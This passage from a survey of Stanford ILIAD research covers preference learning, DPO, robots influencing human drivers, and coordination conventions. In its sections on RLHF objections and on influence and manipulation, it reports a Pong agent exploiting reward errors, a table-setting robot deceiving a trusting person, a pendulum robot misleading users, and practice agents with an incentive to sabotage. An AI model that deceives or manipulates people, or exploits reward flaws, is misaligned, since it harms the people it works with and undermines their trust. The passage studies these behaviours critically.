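where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when a person compares them. The resulting loss contains only the two models' probabilities.

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning with a reference model added. In this case, each clip is one action long and both clips start from the same state. A complete answer to a prompt counts as one action. Contrastive preference learning also covers longer sequences, which could include conversations over several turns, but in 2023 the researchers knew of no dataset of preferences over such conversations.

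The evidence suggests both parallel work and influence. Inverse preference learning and DPO both appeared in May 2023, and Hejna and Sadigh call DPO "concurrent work". Contrastive preference learning, which followed in October, cites DPO. Its co-author Rafael Rafailov was the first author of DPO, and the paper credits him with the idea of linking advantages to log-probabilities.

### Objections to RLHF

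Sadigh, Dragan and Bıyık co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a 32-author paper led by Stephen Casper. Its title distinguishes problems that better methods might solve from limits of the approach itself. The experiments in this section give examples of the first kind, which some newer work addresses.

People may not judge the way the formula assumes, a problem that *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) partly addresses. Many different rewards can also fit the same answers, a problem that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies.

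A policy can also exploit errors in what it has learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could then judge the new behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization*, which does without a separate reward model, leaves open whether its policies also over-optimise and how they behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, presented at a 2026 conference, builds on contrastive preference learning to avoid a related error, in which a value function becomes too optimistic about situations that are rare in the data.

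When household members want opposite things, a robot can learn a separate reward function for each group, but someone still has to decide whose preferences it follows. A person comparing clips also cannot penalise a fault that the clips do not show.

### Language as a source of preferences

An instruction such as "Keep the mug away from my laptop" gives a robot more information than several comparisons could, if the robot can connect the words to its own behaviour. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Minae Kwon, Sadigh and colleagues use a language model to make that connection. The user describes the desired behaviour in a prompt, and the language model evaluates what the agent did against that description to produce the reward. The user has many fewer questions to answer, but the agent learns from the model's interpretation of the prompt, which may not be what the user meant.

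Descriptions can also be ambiguous, since a "cheerful" walk could be fast, bouncy or both. Jaden Clark, Hejna and Sadigh combined language with preference learning for four-legged robots in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025). With this kind of approach, a description can narrow the range of movements, and comparisons can then show which of them a person prefers.

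Other work uses language while the robot is performing a task. *"No, to the Right"* (2023), by Yuchen Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, is about verbal corrections to a robot arm under shared autonomy, where the person and the robot share control.

Vocal Sandbox, a 2024 system by Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, lets people teach a robot arm by talking to it. Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024) describes how a language model translates spoken commands into code that uses skills the robot already has. If the robot does not recognise a toy car, it asks, and the user clicks on the car in an image. If it lacks a skill, such as "zooming in" with a camera, the user moves the arm to demonstrate. The user can also define "pack" as picking something up, going to the gift bag and letting go, and the robot can then pack other items. The robot displays its plan and waits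 for approval before it moves. *ProVox* (2025), also by Grannen and colleagues, focuses on personalisation and proactive planning, so that the user does not have to spell out every step.

### Imitation on a large scale

Much of the lab's recent work trains robots by imitation. The policy learns to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each situation, so it learns from clumsy demonstrations as well as good ones. Even skilled people's demonstrations can conflict. If half of them carry a mug to the left of a laptop and half to the right, a policy that averages their movements may carry it over the laptop.

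*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), by Hejna, Suvir Mirchandani and colleagues, applies a standard statistical measure to the choice of data:

mutual information = (uncertainty about the action) − (uncertainty about the action once the state is known)

Mutual information between situations and actions is high when a dataset contains varied actions but each situation makes the next action predictable. Demonstrations that raise it are therefore easier to imitate consistently. Unlike a preference query, it does not measure whether the owner likes the result, so demonstrations that always carry coffee over the laptop can still score well.

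Stanford ILIAD also lists four large shared projects among its 2024 publications. DROID is a collection of robot data, and Open X-Embodiment includes both robot data and trained models. Karamcheti and Sadigh co-wrote the papers on the other two, Prismatic and OpenVLA. Prismatic is a family of language models that take images as input, and OpenVLA is an open-source model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

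Sadigh co-organised a Stanford conference on robotics in 2025. Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Dorsa Sadigh on Stanford robotics conference* (2025) reports a "critical need for more data" among the event's conclusions. It quotes Sadigh on a different point, that advances in hardware had made it possible to think about how large AI models could influence physical robots.

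## Predicting, influencing and coordinating with people

A robot that knows what its owner wants still has to share roads and rooms with other people, who have their own goals and react to what it does. ILIAD's interaction research studies how robots can predict those reactions and account for them when planning.

### A car that plans for the driver's response

Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and planned to stay out of their way. A car that treats drivers as moving obstacles drives very defensively, and may wait a long time for a gap if it predicts that everyone in the next lane will hold their speed. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the car predict how a driver would respond to each plan it evaluated.

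The car needs a model of the driver for this. The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Call the driver's reward R_H and the car's own reward R_R. From a starting state x, the car plans a sequence of actions u_R and the driver responds with u_H. The car then solves one optimisation problem inside another:

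u_H\*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

The first line predicts the driver's best response to each plan the car might choose. The second picks the best plan for the car, given that response.

Suppose the car can either merge in front of a driver or wait. If it merges, the driver's reward is −1 for braking and −10 for keeping up speed and nearly hitting the car, so the model predicts that the driver will brake. The car's reward is 5 if it merges and the driver brakes, −20 if it merges and the driver doesn't brake, and 1 if it waits. The car therefore merges, though it would wait if the model predicted that the driver would keep up speed.

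The driver may also try to influence the car, which makes the encounter a two-player game. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) avoids solving the full game because it takes too much computation, it may have several solutions, and people don't solve games in everyday driving. The simpler model assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do over the next few moments and responds to that. The car carries out only the first action of its plan and then plans again.

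To improve a plan, the car has to know how the driver's response would change if the plan changed slightly. It has no formula for the response, but the slope of R_H must be zero at the driver's optimum. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

which lets the car search for better plans in close to real time.

Ten licensed drivers tested the method in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward was for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other conditions, it also got a reward for having a particular effect on the driver:

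- To slow the driver down, the car merged in front. People drove significantly more slowly than in the control condition (p < 0.0001).
- To make the driver change lanes, it blocked two lanes. People moved towards the free one, whether that was on the left (p < 0.0001) or the right (p < 0.001).
- To get the driver to cross an intersection first, it backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first (p < 0.0001).

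These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation; nobody programmed them. People reacted in the intended direction but not exactly as the model predicted. The study covered only one human driver at a time.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that the car can also act to find out what a driver is like. For example, it can nudge towards the driver's lane and infer from the reaction whether they are paying attention. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) reports simulations of road networks in which autonomous cars willing to take longer routes cut average travel time to a quarter of its level in the worst case of selfish driving.

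A wrong model of the driver can be dangerous. If the driver in the merging example is looking at a phone, they don't brake, and the car gets −20 instead of 5. Better estimates of the driver don't remove every danger. In the experiments on driver attention, Sadigh found that the car sometimes balanced safety and progress poorly and came dangerously close to the other car or hit it in the simulator.

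### When people misjudge risk

The noisily rational model allows for random mistakes, but it always makes the option with the highest expected reward the most likely choice. People often choose a different option when the outcome is uncertain. Offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, they tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. With any amount of noise, the model predicts that at most half of people will take the $100.

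Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced expected reward with *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. A reward R feels like

v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ × (−R)^β for losses

If α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. A probability p feels like

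w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where a γ below 1 inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Losses have their own version of γ. The robot adds up the distorted rewards, weighted by the distorted probabilities, and puts the total into the noisily rational formula.

If γ is 0.6, for example, an 80% chance feels like about 60%. The gamble then seems worth $78 even if α is 1, so most people should prefer the $100. With the same γ, a 5% chance feels like about 13%.

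Kwon and colleagues first asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. Most people chose to stop whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was the better choice at 5%. The two models fitted about equally well at 95%, but the risk-aware model fitted significantly better at 5% (p < 0.001). When one option was much better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time, so the risk-aware model matters mainly when the expected rewards are close.

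The second task was stacking cups with a Fetch robot. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, most preferred the stable tower, and the risk-aware model again fitted their choices much better.

That model can fit a wide range of behaviour. Inflating a 20% chance should make the unstable tower more tempting, but a low enough α outweighs this by making 105 points feel much less than five times as good as 20. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead a robot to overfit. In the online survey, they also scored the models on the same choices used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters.

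A lab test gives better evidence that the risk-aware model is useful, though it had only ten participants. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot using each model. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would choose the unstable one, and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). They also tended to prefer working with it, but that difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.07).

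The robot still has to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. Both user studies involved single decisions, whereas people who interact with a robot repeatedly can change their strategy.

### Steering a partner over repeated rounds

When an autonomous car slows down for no apparent reason, the driver behind may slow down too. The next day, the same driver may overtake it immediately. A car that learned only from the first encounter would wrongly predict that the driver would slow down again.

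In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method for such repeated encounters. LILI represents the partner's strategy in round i as a short list of numbers, zⁱ. The strategy is *latent*, meaning the robot never observes it directly. It stays fixed during a round and may change before the next one, depending on what happened in the round.

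The method has three parts, which the robot trains together:

1. One neural network, the encoder, takes the robot's own states, actions and rewards from the last round and predicts the partner's next strategy.
2. A second network, the decoder, uses that prediction to forecast what the robot will experience in the next round. Errors in the forecast train both networks, so nobody has to label the partner's strategies.
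3. A policy chooses the robot's actions from the current state and the predicted strategy. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the total reward over all rounds, with later rounds counting for less.

The robot's actions in one round affect the partner's strategy in the next, so the policy can learn to accept a worse result now if that makes the partner's later strategy easier to handle. The policy gets no separate reward for influencing the partner. Unlike the 2016 driving method, LILI doesn't need a model of the partner's reward.

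In one simulation, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved clockwise if the robot finished the round inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current round followed the target closely. The full version deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target near the robot's starting point.

Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked a shot. The blocker stopped 18% of shots when it moved at random. With standard reinforcement learning it stopped 44%, because it learned to defend only one half of the table. With LILI it stopped 91% over the last 100 rounds.

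Blocks on the left earned a bonus. Against the version of LILI without influence, the striker aimed left, middle and right equally often. The full version got the striker to aim left 41% of the time, fairly close to the 50% maximum for a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row. The average reward per round rose from 1.0 to 1.15.

The paper has much less evidence from tests with people, and it shows a robot influencing another robot but not a person. One expert human player took 40 shots against each of two policies, also aiming away from the last block. LILI without influence blocked 29 shots, and standard reinforcement learning blocked 18. Xie and colleagues had meant to test the full version of LILI on people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shots were imperfect. Pandemic restrictions had also delayed their access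 to the lab, and they dropped a planned study with more than ten participants.

Stanford ILIAD's *Learning and Influencing Interactions* describes a later method that steers the partner towards a stable strategy, which makes the robot's learning problem easier.

### Influence and manipulation

A robot that can influence people for their benefit can also do so for its own. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a person and a robot set a table. In each of two rounds, only one of them can carry plates, and they can carry at most two. Both get one point for every plate on the table at the end. In each round, the robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of the number they carry. The person doesn't know the robot's penalty for carrying plates and has to infer it from what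 the robot does.

| How the person reasons | Robot carries | Person carries | Plates on table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusts the robot's actions | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

A trusting person who sees the robot bring one plate concludes that carrying must be hard for it, and fetches two more. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and fewer plates reach the table. The robot deceives because it maximises its reward against a model of a trusting person, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. A person who considers that the robot might be misleading them can avoid being deceived, but only with good reason to expect that the robot's cost is low. Someone with no idea of the cost does no better than the trusting person.

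Losey and Sadigh also had ten people use a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pendulum. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by unbalancing the pendulum, to get the person to take over. People then put in more effort (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). They also wrongly concluded that the robot's goal wasn't to keep it upright, but felt about as sure as before that they understood the goal.

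Losey and Sadigh defend such behaviour as a remedy for over-assistance. A rehabilitation robot can leave the patient too little to do, so making the patient take over may help. In a simulation of two partners pushing a table, the robot also improved the outcome for both by misleading a partner who trusted it.

This defence is reasonable for a patient who has agreed to be pushed, but it does not apply to the plates example, where the person does extra work because of a false belief and gets a worse result. The same mathematics produces both behaviours, and whether the person benefits depends on the reward the designer gives the robot.

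The 2016 driving method leaves the same choice to the designer. It uses the driver's reward to predict what the driver will do, but the car gives that reward no weight in its own planning unless someone adds it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver's actions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planning was starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes a way to build courtesy into their plans.

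Still, a driver who brakes for a merging car is reacting to what the car is really doing, whereas the robot with one plate succeeds only because the person believes something false. A rule against deception would therefore stop the plate robot but not a car that forces its way into every gap. To restrain the car, a designer would also have to account for the burden on other drivers.

### Coordinating through conventions

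Partners who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. A *convention* is one of several equally good solutions to a problem like this. An agent that trains only with copies of itself may learn one convention and then fail with a person who uses another.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide what an agent learns into the rules of the task and the habits of a particular partner. With a new partner, the agent keeps what it knows about the task and learns only the new habits. With a familiar partner on a similar new task, it can reuse what it knows about the partner. This assumes that partners carry their habits from one task to another. The researchers studied this assumption with pairs of people,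 so the study did not test how well the agent works with a human partner.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, train an agent to work with unfamiliar partners by having it practise with partners that follow different conventions. Their method, CoMeDi, creates these practice partners one at a time. It rewards each new partner for doing well with a copy of itself and penalises it for doing well with earlier partners, which pushes it towards a new convention.

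The penalty also gives the new partner a reason to sabotage the game whenever it recognises an earlier partner. To discourage this, the method starts some games from situations that mixed pairs have reached, then rewards the new partner for cooperating with a copy of itself. A final agent then trains with the whole collection of partners.

The researchers tested CoMeDi with people in Overcooked, a two-player cooking video game. People scored 3.25 on average with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only agent tested that beat this score (p = 0.045). The result is only narrowly significant, but the players' behaviour supports the idea behind the method. The convention found by ordinary training matched their behaviour in only half of the situations where the conventions differed, and no player followed any single convention throughout.

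People can also tell an agent which convention they expect. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, tried this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. One instruction told the agent that if its partner named the colour of some of its cards, it should play those cards. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the situation, and estimates how likely each action is under the instruction. In one version of the method, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

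Q(s, a) + λ × log p(a | instruction, s)

where Q is the expected future reward, as in the previous section, p is the language model's estimate, and λ sets how much the instruction counts. If two actions have equal Q-values and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent takes the first. A small λ settles ties like this without making the agent take a much worse action.

The method produced agents with different hinting conventions when given different instructions. People coordinated much better with an agent when they knew the instruction it had trained on, and they thought that it followed the instruction. CoMeDi suits partners who have agreed on nothing in advance, while an instruction is simpler when someone can write the convention down and tell both partners.

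### Helping and teaching people

Some of the lab's robots help people with everyday tasks. Stanford ILIAD estimates that almost a million American adults have physical disabilities that make it hard to pick up a bite of food or pour a drink. A robot arm on a wheelchair can help, but the user has to control the position and angle of a fork with a simple joystick. The lab's method learns a few *latent actions* that each coordinate the whole arm, so one push of the joystick can move the fork towards a marshmallow. Later versions add shared autonomy for precise movements, and use spoken or written instructions to clarify what the user wants. The lab also lists papers on robots that skewer food, scoop it up and place it in a person's mouth.

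*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), by Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, applies shared control to teaching. Unlike an assistive arm, which succeeds if the person gets to eat, a robot teacher succeeds only if the person can later manage with less help. The title echoes an idea from education, that people learn best from tasks they can almost do alone. A robot that teaches this way has to judge how much help to give as well as what the person is trying to do.

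*Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), by Du, Grannen and colleagues, is a case study of Snoopie, a robot that sets the pace for runners. Enjoyment matters because a runner who dislikes training with the robot can stop.
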